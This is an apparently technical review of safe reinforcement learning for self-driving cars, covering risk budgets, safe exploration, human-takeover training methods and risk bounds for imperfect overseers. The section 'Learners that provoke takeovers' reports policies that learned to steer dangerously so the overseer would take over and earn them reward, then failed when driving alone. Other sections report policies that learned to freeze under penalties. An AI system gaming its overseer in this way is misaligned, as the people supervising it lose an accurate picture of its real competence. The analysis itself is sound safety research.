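Even a budget that holds from the first episode limits only the average. A budget of 0.1 collisions per episode still allows 1,000 collisions over 10,000 episodes. Allowing only one would require a budget of 0.0001, and checking such a low rate from outcomes alone takes a very large number of episodes.

The average also hides how the unsafe events are distributed. If the cost counts seconds spent too close to another car, 0.1 per episode could mean one second in every tenth episode or a hundred seconds in every thousandth. A *chance constraint* instead limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode:

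$$P(\text{every state in the episode is safe})\ge 1-\delta.$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most $\delta$, but the reverse is not true. With $\delta=0.1$, a chance constraint permits 1,000 unsafe episodes out of 10,000.

Mestres and colleagues developed a training method that can handle either kind of limit and keeps the policy close to it throughout training. Let $V_0$ be the quantity to minimise, such as the negative return, and let $V_1$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, so that a safe policy has $V_1\le 0$. Each update changes the policy's parameters in the direction $\xi$ that is closest to the steepest improvement, $-\nabla V_0$, among those that satisfy

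$$\alpha V_1+\nabla V_1^{\top}\xi+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2\le 0,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. This resembles a barrier function that acts on the policy's parameters instead of the car's motion. Far below the limit, almost any moderate change is acceptable. Close to it, the update has to avoid adding risk.

If the first policy is safe, later ones exceed the limit by at most a small margin, with high probability. The margin depends on how accurately the method can estimate the risk and its gradient, and accurate estimates take many episodes. The published formula requires about 226,000 episodes per update just to estimate the collision probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence across all of 1,000 updates. Estimating the gradient can require far more if the policy has many parameters. Running that many episodes is feasible only in a simulator, where Mestres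 and colleagues trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. The policies then worked on the real machines without further training, although the experiments did not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

### Expanding a known safe region

Some methods aim to avoid every unsafe state, with high probability, by starting from states that are known to be safe and moving outwards in small steps. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, proposed an influential version. Each state has an unknown safety value, which must stay above a threshold $h$. The learner measures this value, with some noise, in the states it visits. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes similar states have similar values, then gives a lower confidence bound $l(s')$ for each state $s'$. A nearby state $s$ counts as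 safe if

$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h,$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states and $L$, the *Lipschitz constant*, is the fastest rate at which safety can change.

For example, suppose a car is learning how fast it can take a bend and must stay at least 0.5 m from the edge of its lane. At 30 km/h, it stays at least 1.1 m away. If each extra km/h reduces this distance by at most 0.1 m, every speed up to 36 km/h is safe. If the car then tries 36 km/h and stays at least 0.8 m away, the safe range extends to 39 km/h. But if the tyres suddenly lose grip at 38 km/h, the assumed 0.1 m limit was wrong, and the car may leave its lane at a speed that the method had classified as safe.

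A state also has to be reachable through safe states, and the learner must be able to get back from it. Among the states that meet these conditions and could extend the safe region, the learner visits the one it is most uncertain about. Turchetta and colleagues tested this with a simulated rover on a 120 m by 70 m map of real Martian terrain. The rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without taking an unsafe action. When the researchers removed the requirement for a way back, the rover soon got stuck.

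For this test, they used less cautious settings than their proof requires, aiming for safety at each step rather than over the whole run. They explain that every step beyond the known safe region uses part of the "probability budget" for failure. If each of 525 steps had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of completing them all safely would be about 0.5%. Limiting the total risk to 5% would allow only about 0.01% per step, which would make exploration very slow.

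*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, a method that reduces the amount of exploration. Another algorithm, which need not be safe, suggests what to try. GoOSE then gathers only the evidence needed to determine whether that suggestion is safe, without mapping the entire safe region. For a car, this would mean testing speeds only for the bends on its route.

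### Why traffic breaks the assumptions

The slope of a Martian hill stays the same while the rover explores, and neighbouring points have similar heights. In traffic, a small change in one car's approach can change the outcome sharply. In Bouton and colleagues' simulation, for example, a driver may yield to a car that will arrive in 1.9 seconds but not to one that will arrive in 2.1 seconds, so a difference of 0.2 seconds can turn a comfortable merge into a collision. A value of $L$ large enough to cover such a jump would prevent the learner from drawing any conclusion about nearby states.

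A state can also stop being safe within a second because another driver brakes. And a car often can't return to where it was. For example, it can't reverse out of a junction with traffic behind it. The 2016 method also assumes that the learner knows exactly where each action will take it, but in a merge the result depends on what the other drivers do.

### Recent guarantees and where they have been tested

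Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) proposes a method that keeps every visited state safe with high probability. It replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, so adding a measurement always takes the same amount of time, whereas doubling the data makes a Gaussian process take about eight times longer to compute. The method found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method, with no violations, but the tests used grid worlds and Martian terrain rather than driving. It still requires a known Lipschitz constant and exact knowledge of where each action leads.

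Vignola and colleagues drop the requirement for exact knowledge. Their method draws $M$ possible models of how the system might behave and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within a tightened limit under all of them. The guarantee depends on at least one sampled model being close to reality. To ensure this with probability $1-\delta$, the method needs

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)},$$

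where $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far reality can differ from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows with the required precision. With four variables, $\delta=5\%$ and $B^2/2+\phi=2$, about 9,000 models are enough. If $B^2/2+\phi$ is 5, the number is about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were sufficient in practice, but a car that relies on fewer no longer has the formal guarantee.

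*ActSafe* (As et al., 2025) also guarantees safety while it learns, but it explores first and pursues its task only afterwards. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) reports expanding the safe region on classic control tasks without safety violations.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It learned on the real car, making 60 decisions per second despite delays in the controls and measurements. Over five training runs, its reward roughly doubled compared with the cautious starting policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit. This is evidence that a vehicle can improve by exploring under a risk budget. However, tyres don't react as other road users do, and none of these recent papers reports a test in traffic. The guarantee also requires a starting policy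 that is safe under every plausible model of the vehicle, which is very hard to establish among human drivers.

The table compares these bounds, which depend on physics and models and not on how often an overseer makes mistakes.

| Method | What is bounded | When the bound holds | What must be assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cages (Kuutti and colleagues) | Minimum braking for a given headway and time to collision; collisions are not provably limited | At every step | Correct measurements and enough grip for the braking to work |
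| Reachability filter (Krasowski and colleagues) | Collisions that the car itself causes | At every step, including during training | Others stay within the assumed physical limits and traffic rules; the sensors detect everyone |
| Control barrier function | Departures from a defined safe region | At every step, if the car starts inside the region | A valid barrier function and accurate models of braking and of other road users |
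| Risk budget with a Lagrangian | Expected cost per episode | Usually near convergence | Training converges and the cost estimates are accurate |
| Constrained policy updates (Mestres and colleagues) | Expected cost or the probability of an unsafe episode, plus a small margin | Throughout training, with high probability | A safe first policy, limited estimation errors and very many episodes |
| Pessimistic safety critic (Wendl and colleagues) | Expected discounted cost per episode | In every episode, with high probability | A safe fallback policy and reliable estimates of the model's uncertainty |
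| Sampled models (Vignola and colleagues) | Expected cost per episode | In every episode, with high probability | A safe first policy and at least one sampled model close to reality |
| Safe-region expansion (Turchetta and colleagues, Murali and colleagues) | Visits to unsafe states | At every step, with high probability | A safe starting region, gradual changes in safety, known results of each action and a way back |

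## Letting a human take over while the policy learns

The filters in the previous section need equations for braking distances and for what other road users can do. A person at the controls needs neither, and can step in for reasons that nobody wrote down in advance. If $a_n$ is the learner's proposed action and $a_h$ is the person's, the car executes

$$\hat a = I(s,a_n)\,a_h+\big(1-I(s,a_n)\big)\,a_n,$$

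where $I$ is 1 if the person intervenes and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner wants to accelerate at 1 m/s² towards a queue and the overseer brakes at 3 m/s². The car then brakes at 3 m/s², whereas RAIL would blend the two actions. The average of $I$ over all steps is the takeover rate.

A human takeover can prevent a collision even if the learning method ignores it. Whether it also improves the policy depends on how the method uses it, and early methods used very little of the information in a takeover.

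### From ending the episode to showing the way out

Li and colleagues, who developed HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), write that in Saunders and colleagues' scheme the person intervenes by ending the episode. That is easy in a simulator, where the next episode can start at once, but nobody can reset a car in moving traffic. Ending the episode also signals that something was wrong without showing the learner what to do instead.

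In human-gated imitation, the car keeps moving when a person intervenes. With HG-DAgger (2019), a person decides when to take over and drives the car back to a safe state, and the policy learns to copy these corrections. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR, 2020) does the same but gives the corrections extra weight in training. Li and colleagues tested both methods in the MetaDrive simulator, starting each with 30,000 steps of recorded driving. IWR reached its destination in 64% of test drives and HG-DAgger in 4%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra weight, but they ran each method only once. Both methods discard the learner's own driving between takeovers, and neither gives it an incentive to need fewer takeovers.

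Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, combined takeovers with reinforcement learning, so that the learner could use its own driving as well as the corrections. The overseer in their method, EGPO, is a trained policy $\mathcal E$ instead of a person. It takes control whenever it would have been unlikely to choose the learner's action itself:

$$\mathcal E(a_n\mid s)<\eta .$$

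The threshold $\eta$ determines how much freedom the learner has. At zero the overseer never intervenes, and a high threshold leaves the learner little room to explore. The rule does not require anyone to define danger, but it also blocks good actions that the overseer would never have considered. In the tests it still had a success rate of 85%, against 57% for a rule based on distances to other vehicles and the road edge.

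EGPO trained for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of simulated driving. The finished policy succeeded about as often as its overseer (85% vs. 86% of drives) and had fewer safety violations per drive (0.56 vs. 1.26). When Peng and colleagues used overseers that succeeded in only 60% or 30% of test drives, the policy committed more violations during training and performed worse afterward. They also proved an upper limit on training risk that depends on the overseer's error rate.

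### How a takeover becomes a training signal

EGPO still uses a reward from the simulator. HACO, which followed in 2022, learns without one. Each takeover supplies a state, the action that the person rejected and the action that the person took. From these, HACO trains a *proxy value function* $Q(s,a)$, which takes the place of the expected return. Part of the training minimises

$$I(s,a_n)\,\big[Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big],$$

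which lowers the value of the rejected action and raises the value of the person's. This resembles the penalty in conservative Q-learning, except that it applies only where somebody intervened.

The expression determines which action should have the higher value, but not how large the difference should be. A method from 2023, *proxy value propagation* (PVP), developed the idea further, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, built on it. Their method is called H-DSAC (Human-Guided Distributional Soft Actor-Critic), and the team, at Tianjin University, is not the one behind HACO. H-DSAC uses fixed targets: 1 for the person's action and −1 for the rejected one. Its network predicts a normal distribution of values with mean $Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and for a target $y$ the loss is essentially

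$$\frac{(y-Q)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma .$$

The push on $Q$ is proportional to $(y-Q)/\sigma^2$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network values the rejected action at 0.6 and the person's action at 0.2. The push is then $-1.6/0.25=-6.4$ for the rejected action and $0.8/0.25=3.2$ for the person's, so the larger error gets the stronger correction.

Most steps have no takeover and therefore no label. Temporal-difference learning gives them values by working backwards from later steps. The target for an unlabelled step is

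$$y=\gamma\big(Z(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is an action that the learner would choose there and $Z$ is a value drawn from the predicted distribution. The term with $\alpha$ encourages the learner to keep trying varied actions. This is the usual target from reinforcement learning without the reward, so apart from that term, everything the network learns about good and bad driving comes from takeovers.

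For example, suppose the car drifts towards a parked van and the person takes over. Steering away is given a value of 1 and carrying on a value of −1. While the learner is equally likely to do either, the expected value at that moment is 0, and so is the value of the steps that led to it. Once the learner steers away 90% of the time, the expected value is $0.9-0.1=0.8$. With $\gamma=0.99$, HACO's setting, and ten decisions per second, a step one second earlier gets $0.99^{10}\times0.8\approx0.72$. If the learner carried on 90% of the time, the same step would get −0.72.

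Finally, the policy shifts towards actions with higher values. None of these steps measures collisions. The learner gets no negative label for a near-miss that the overseer doesn't notice, and a competent merge gets −1 if the overseer grabs the wheel during it. The proxy value therefore represents what the overseer tolerates, which is the same as safety only if the overseer judges well.

### H-DSAC in simulation

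Li and colleagues in Tianjin trained H-DSAC in 20 MetaDrive scenarios and tested it in 10 others. A person watched the car on a screen and took over with a steering wheel and pedals. The safety cost counts collisions with vehicles and obstacles. In the table, the cost per 1,000 steps is calculated from the published totals.

| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a person | Training safety cost | Cost per 1,000 steps | Test success |
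|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,940 | 7.9 | 73% |
| DSAC, the method H-DSAC extends | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,440 | 7.4 | 77% |
| Behaviour cloning | Recordings only | 50,000 | None | None | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning | Recordings only | 50,000 | None | None | 9% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 | 1.1 | 30% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 37,100 | 49 | 1.0 | 70% |
| PVP | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 0.7 | 80% |
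| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 0.6 | 83% |
| The person driving alone | No training | 50,000 | 23 | 0.5 | 97% |

Takeovers were a far better use of the person's time than recordings. H-DSAC needed less than a third as many human-driven steps as the recordings contained, yet it reached 83%, while the two methods that learned only from recordings reached 0% and 9%. This is probably because takeovers happen in situations caused by the learner's own mistakes, and recordings of a good driver leave those situations out. The cloned policy had the fewest collisions per test drive, 0.12 against 0.31 for H-DSAC, but it also had the lowest return, so it probably collided less because it did not drive as far.

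As with RAIL, the training totals make supervision look safer than it is. SAC's total safety cost was 247 times as high as H-DSAC's, but SAC also drove 20 times as many steps, so the gap per step is about 12-fold. The learner drove only 35,200 of H-DSAC's 50,000 steps. If all of H-DSAC's collisions happened during those steps, the learner's rate was 0.9 collisions per 1,000 steps, about a ninth of SAC's.

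The comparison also depends on which unsupervised learner is the baseline. SAC did better in HACO's experiments, so HACO's advantage over it per step was only about threefold. In a small EGPO trial with a human overseer on a single map, the learner had about 6 violations in 15,000 steps, compared with about 450 in 185,000 steps for a version of SAC with a cost limit. That is a 74-fold difference in total and a sixfold difference per step. The total still matters for estimating how many collisions it takes to train a policy, but the rate per step is the better guide to how much protection the overseer provides while the policy is driving.

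Even with that protection, training was far from safe by real-road standards. HACO's 30,000 steps took about 50 minutes and included about 30 violations, or about one every 100 seconds. Some of these may only have been collisions with traffic cones. In the H-DSAC experiment, a person driving alone also had 23 collisions, so many of the remaining violations may come from the difficulty of the simulated course rather than from the learner.

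H-DSAC's clearest advantage over PVP is in test safety, where its safety cost was 0.31 per drive and PVP's was 0.65. Each method had only three training runs, but this gap is well beyond the variation between runs, unlike the differences in test success and training safety cost. Results for the imitation methods are less certain. HG-DAgger succeeded in 30% of test drives here but 4% in HACO's experiments, which used the same simulator.

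### Learning on campus roads

Li and colleagues then trained H-DSAC on a real vehicle on their university's roads, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The policy started from random settings. An operator could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Software converted lidar detections into 240 distances to nearby obstacles, the same format as in the simulator. The policy also received the car's speed, its position in the lane and the next 30 points on its route.

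Learning without a reward is particularly convenient on a real road. The method does not need a finishing bonus or a sensor that detects every fault, and training has no episodes, so nobody has to drive the car back to a starting point. The vehicle kept driving under supervision for 100,000 steps, which is 2.8 hours at ten decisions per second, although the paper gives the time as about two hours.

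For the first 10,000 steps, the car moved almost at random and the operator took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, but its speed still fluctuated. Takeovers increased again at about 50,000 steps, when the team introduced more complex situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, but they were less frequent by step 60,000. By about 80,000 steps, the car could complete the training route without help. It also drove a second route on the same campus, where it steered around an obstacle and crossed a busy junction.

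This shows that a vehicle can learn basic driving from takeovers in an afternoon, but it is much weaker evidence of safety. The paper reports one training run and gives no count of collisions or near-misses on the campus. The takeover rate can fall because the policy has improved, but also because the operator has become more tolerant or less attentive. Even if nobody had to intervene during the last 20,000 steps, those steps cover only 33 minutes of driving, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as one necessary takeover every 11 minutes.

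### Learners that provoke takeovers

Both EGPO and HACO penalize the learner for takeovers. When their developers removed the penalty, both policies learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road and failed every test drive.

In EGPO, the learner collects reward even while the overseer is driving, so the easiest way to get a high return is to propose a dangerous action and let the overseer take over. This looks like competent driving in training, but the car leaves the road in testing, when there is no overseer. HACO has no reward, but it assigns high proxy values to the person's actions, and an action that forces a takeover leads to more of them. In both methods, the high values are those of the learner and overseer driving together, and the learner cannot achieve them alone.

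EGPO's remedy is a limit on how often the overseer may be in control. The learner maximises its return subject to

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t I_t\Big]\le C,$$

where $I_t$ is 1 on each step with a takeover and $C$ is 20 steps per episode. This is a risk budget with takeovers in place of collisions, and EGPO enforces it with a price $\lambda$ on each one. The price rule in the previous section only adds up past excesses, so it reacts slowly and can overshoot. Peng and colleagues add a term that is proportional to the current excess $\delta$ and another that depends on how fast the excess is changing:

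$$\lambda = K_p\,\delta+K_i\sum\delta+K_d\,\Delta\delta .$$

With $K_p=5$ and $K_i=0.01$, an average of 50 takeover steps per episode exceeds the limit by 30. The first term immediately adds 150 to the penalty and drops to zero when the excess does, while the accumulated term adds only 0.3 per update. Without the two added terms, training was unstable and test success fell from 85% to 67%.

As with a filter, engineers can detect this dependence by testing the policy without the overseer and tracking the takeover rate, which should fall as the policy improves.

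### Learners that stop moving

Penalizing the learner for takeovers can also produce a policy that doesn't drive at all. When Li and colleagues gave HACO's learner a fixed penalty of 1 when the person intervened, the resulting policy stayed at its starting point in the tests.

They suggest that this happened because people intervene late. Suppose the car starts to drift, and the person takes the wheel half a second later, when the learner is already steering back. The learner then receives the fixed penalty for steering back, which was correct, and none for the drift. If this happens often, the learner finds no reliable connection between good driving and low penalties, and standing still may look like the safest choice.

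HACO's remedy is to base the charge on how far the two actions differ:

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, each written as a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the learner is already steering back and the person does the same, the cost is close to 0. If the learner accelerates in a straight line and the person brakes, the cost is 2. If both accelerate at 0.5 but the learner steers 0.2 to the left and the person 0.2 to the right, it is about 0.28.

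HACO charges this cost only on the first step of a takeover, because the learner's later proposals did not cause it. A second network, the *intervention value function* $Q^{\text{int}}$, estimates the total future cost:

$$Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)=C(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q^{\text{int}}(s',a')\big].$$

The policy maximises $Q-Q^{\text{int}}$, plus a bonus for varied actions. A takeover with a penalty of 2 therefore also counts against an action one second earlier, by about 1.8, so part of the penalty applies to the drift that caused the problem.

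The cosine compares only the directions of the actions, not their sizes. If the learner brakes gently in a straight line and the person brakes as hard as possible, the cost is 0, although gentle braking might have caused a crash. The proxy value function would still rate the gentle braking below the emergency stop, but the cost does not reinforce that preference. A cost based on the distance between the two actions would avoid this problem.

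These tests suggest a problem but don't establish how large it is. Each ran only once because human time was limited, and nobody measured how often the flat penalty fell on a correct action. Judged on safety violations alone, the policy that stood still would look better than the full version of HACO, with 0.42 violations per test drive compared with 0.79.

The length of each takeover also matters. HACO succeeded in 83% of test drives when the person intervened often and briefly, but in only 40% when the person intervened rarely and then drove for a long time. Frequent short takeovers give the learner more comparisons between its own actions and the person's, but they also require more of the person's attention.

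### Why supervised learners drive cautiously

Li and colleagues report that HACO's policies drive more conservatively than policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, going slowly and often yielding at junctions. This is because a person who rescues a car from a risky situation usually slows it down, so most of the high labels go to slowing down. HACO's test return was 349, compared with 387 for SAC, although the two had almost the same success rate.

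The consequences are more serious for a merge into dense traffic. An overseer who sees the car edging towards a 2 m gap can't tell whether the other driver is about to yield. The overseer reasonably brakes, which gives the attempt a value of −1. After a few such takeovers, the policy stays on the ramp. The takeover rate, the usual measure of successful training, then falls to zero because nobody has a reason to intervene while the car is waiting.

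A policy that learns under an overseer need not become over-cautious. EGPO's policy averaged 27.5 km/h, similar to its overseer, while a cloned policy averaged 15 km/h. EGPO's environment rewards progress, which counteracts the overseer's caution, and its overseer was a policy trained to reach the destination. With a human overseer, engineers could add a modest reward for progress or ask the overseer to demonstrate some merges instead of always braking. They should also count completed manoeuvres, for the same reason they should with an anomaly predictor that raises too many false alarms.

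### Learning from an unreliable overseer

The methods so far assume that the person watches constantly and drives well. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, drop both assumptions. In their method, AGSA, a separate network called the *gate* decides when to ask for a takeover. It estimates the long-term value of asking and of not asking, and asks if

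$$Q_g(s,1)>Q_g(s,0).$$

After each takeover, the person says whether the situation was worth interrupting for and whether they drove better than in their previous takeover. The gate learns from both answers. Xue and colleagues argue that people's judgments afterwards are more accurate than their actions in the moment, when they may be tired or working over a slow connection.

The learner receives a reward of −1 for the step just before a human takeover and 0 for its other steps, and temporal-difference learning passes the penalty back to earlier mistakes. It does not copy the person's driving, which serves only to get the car out of trouble. A clumsy rescue therefore does no lasting damage to the policy, but the learner also gets no example of a good one.

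In principle, this allows the learner to surpass its overseer. In three simulated walking and running tasks, AGSA's learners scored 83 to 114 on a scale where an expert scores 100, although their overseers performed at only about 20% of the best level. But a program supplied the answers in these tests, based on the true reward or on value estimates, and its answers were probably more accurate than a person's would be.

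In the driving test, students with little or no experience of MetaDrive controlled the car by keyboard. The researchers added random delays and sometimes sped up the simulation. Training lasted 20,000 steps.

| Method | Steps that required human attention | Training safety cost | Test success | Safety cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.1 |
| RLIF, which gives −1 before each human-initiated takeover | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.9 |
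| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.8 |

AGSA more than doubled the success rate with less than half of the attention. Its test safety cost and return were both higher than RLIF's, and the two had similar safety costs relative to how much of the task they completed. None of these policies was close to safe. The results also depend heavily on the conditions, since PVP reached 80% in the H-DSAC experiment, with longer training and without the added delays.

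AGSA's reduced need for human attention is its most doubtful benefit for a car on a road. When the gate does not request help, nobody needs to be watching, so there is no human backup if it misses a danger. In a survey, AGSA's participants reported less stress than PVP's (2.0 against 3.5 out of 5), which Xue and colleagues attribute partly to participants not being directly responsible for safety violations. On a public road, somebody has to be responsible for them, so a safety driver would have to watch all the time and most of the reduction in attention would be lost. The gate could still be useful for choosing when to request a demonstration.

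The gate is meant to improve on two simpler triggers. One requests help when the learner is uncertain, like the advice system tested at simulated junctions, but the learner can stop being uncertain about a dangerous place after a few visits. The other learns to imitate people's past interventions, including unnecessary ones. In an example from MetaDrive, the uncertainty trigger failed to request help when the car was pointing the wrong way, and the imitation trigger requested help when the car was safe.

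### Copying corrections while the car is in use

A large driving model may already know how to drive and need only occasional correction. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, describe HiL-OBC, which keeps an existing policy and trains a smaller network on human corrections. The small network predicts what a person would do and the probability $P_{\text{to}}$ that the person would take over. The car then executes a blend:

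$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(s)=P_{\text{to}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{human}}(s)+\big(1-P_{\text{to}}(s)\big)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(s).$$

If the existing policy steers at −0.1, the predicted human steering is −0.3, and the takeover probability is 0.75, then the car steers at −0.25. Like RAIL's blend, this weighted average can turn two safe actions into an unsafe one.

Shi and colleagues tested the method only in CARLA. The table shows the results for LMDrive, a driving model that follows instructions in ordinary language. The driving score combines route completion with a violation score, and higher is better for both.

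| Routes | Driving score before | Driving score after | Violation score before | Violation score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 27.0 | 35.6 | 0.724 | 0.650 |
| Short | 50.4 | 64.0 | 0.745 | 0.856 |
| Very short | 52.1 | 72.6 | 0.787 | 0.920 |

The abstract reports better driving with fewer violations, but on long routes the violation score got worse for all three driving models in the study. This is partly because the improved policy drives further and has more opportunities to break a rule. LMDrive completed 54.8% of the long routes, up from 46.9%. If each violation multiplies the score by a fixed factor, the extra distance alone would lower LMDrive's score from 0.724 to about 0.69, which is only about half of the actual decline. The gain on short routes is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the original score as 0.845 instead of 0.745.

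A small number of corrections can be worse than none. With 1,500 frames of human intervention, LMDrive's completion of long routes fell from 46.9% to 35.1%, and its driving score dropped slightly. With 3,000 frames, the driving score rose to 30.7. Shi and colleagues suspect that the network had too few examples to predict when a person would take over, so it changed the steering at the wrong moments. Engineers who collect corrections in batches should therefore test each new version in simulation before using it on the road, even if every correction was good.

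The overseer's driving experience made little difference. On long routes, the driving score was 35.6 with corrections from experienced drivers and 34.5 with corrections from inexperienced drivers. The tasks were simple, and most people could correct an obvious wrong turn. The inexperienced people in the AGSA study also had to cope with delays and unpredictable speed, so the two results are compatible.

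### Letting software decide when to intervene

AGSA's gate still calls a person every time. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train software that decides when to intervene and also carries out most of the corrections. They tested it on a robot arm, not a vehicle. The system estimates how close the task is to completion, as a value $V_t$ between 0 and 1, and measures how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate $\epsilon$:

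$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big].$$

Recent steps count most because $\gamma_r$ is less than 1. Suppose $V_t$ has stayed at 0.3 for five steps, the expected progress is 0.02 per step and $\gamma_r$ is 0.9. The sum is then about 0.082 and $R_t$ is about 0.057. If $V_t$ had stayed at 0.9 instead, $R_t$ would be only 0.008. The score is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. When it crosses a threshold, the software looks up a similar past failure, finds a better state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the arm towards it.

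Across five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the share of training steps that needed a person fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The evidence that the final policy improved is weaker. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 test attempts per task, a difference of seven successes in 100 could be chance.

The trigger detects stalled progress, which is a reasonable sign of trouble when a robot is handling a towel. In driving, it would respond to a car stuck behind a stopped lorry but not to one moving steadily towards a pedestrian. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that human supervision remains important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures. In a car, software of this kind could take over tedious corrections, such as getting the car moving again after it hesitates at a junction. The human overseer would have less to do but would still have to catch the dangerous errors.

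## What the overseer misses

Peng and colleagues proved an upper limit on the risk of supervised training. It depends mainly on $\varepsilon$, the highest probability in any state that the overseer's own action leads to an unsafe state. With $c_t$ equal to 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the expected discounted number of failures during training satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma K}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

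Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\eta$ is EGPO's threshold for intervening. $K$ is the size of the largest set of actions the overseer permits in any state. If steering and acceleration each run from −1 to 1, all possible actions cover an area of 4, so $K=1$ means the overseer never permits more than a quarter of them.

### Where the bound comes from

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\eta$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 1. An overseer driving alone fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, so the discounted sum of its failure probabilities is at most $\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.01.

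The proof then adds the extra risk from letting the learner drive. It uses a standard result, the performance difference lemma, which compares each action with what would have happened if the overseer had driven from that point on. Steps on which the overseer is in control add nothing on average. A permitted action by the learner can add risk in two ways:

- The action may be unsafe in itself. The overseer would choose each permitted action with a probability density of at least $\eta$, so if the unsafe ones covered an area $u$, the overseer would fail with a probability of at least $\eta u$. The area can therefore be at most $\varepsilon/\eta$, or 0.0002.
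- The action may leave the car in a worse position, from which even the overseer is more likely to fail later. The overseer's later failures total at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so this adds at most $\gamma K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.0099.

Dividing both by $1-\gamma$, to account for all future steps, gives 0.02 and 0.99. Adding the overseer's own 0.01 gives a bound of 1.02 discounted failures.

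A steady failure rate of 1% per step would give a discounted total of 1, so the bound allows roughly one failure every 100 steps. At ten decisions per second, that is one failure every ten seconds, whereas the overseer alone would fail at most about once in 17 minutes. To bring the bound back to 0.01, $\varepsilon$ would have to drop to about one in a million.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. Peng and colleagues assume that the overseer's failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, including any bad position that the learner gets the car into. On each step, then, the chance of an unsafe action by the learner is at most $\varepsilon/\eta$, and the chance of one by the overseer is at most $\varepsilon$. Adding these up over all steps gives

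$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\eta}\Big),$$

which is 0.03 in the example. The term with $K$, which makes up almost all of the published bound, is unnecessary, and an error rate of about one in 30,000 would be enough to reach 0.01.

One weakness of both versions is that they limit the size of the unsafe area but not how often the learner chooses an action inside it. The proof holds only if the learner's probability density never exceeds 1, which requires its choices to be well spread out. If a trained policy keeps both steering and acceleration within a range 0.1 wide, its density is about 100. An unsafe area of 0.0002 could then account for 2% of its actions, and the shorter bound rises from 0.03 to about 2.

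The more serious weakness is the assumption that the overseer is equally reliable in every situation. Suppose a person fails on one step in 10,000 in ordinary driving but on one in ten in an emergency. If the learner creates emergencies on 1% of steps, the average failure rate is about 11 in 10,000, or 11 times the rate in ordinary driving.

Raising $\eta$ lowers the bound but also leaves less room to learn. In the tests, the policy performed worse as $\eta$ rose above 0.05. At $\eta = 0.05$, the shorter bound is 0.21, seven times its value at $\eta = 0.5$.

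### When the person does not intervene

EGPO's main overseer was a trained policy that never stopped checking. For HACO, which relies on a person, Li and colleagues added a second error rate, $\kappa$, for unsafe actions that the person lets through. Their bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K\Big),$$

where $K$ now measures how much the person tolerates. The line before this one in their proof has $\varepsilon$ where the final line has $\varepsilon^2$, and the difference is large. With $\kappa=0.001$ and the other values as before, the published bound is 0.11, but the preceding line gives 1.10. The published figure holds anyway, because the same step-by-step count as above gives $(\varepsilon+\kappa)/(1-\gamma)$, which is also 0.11.

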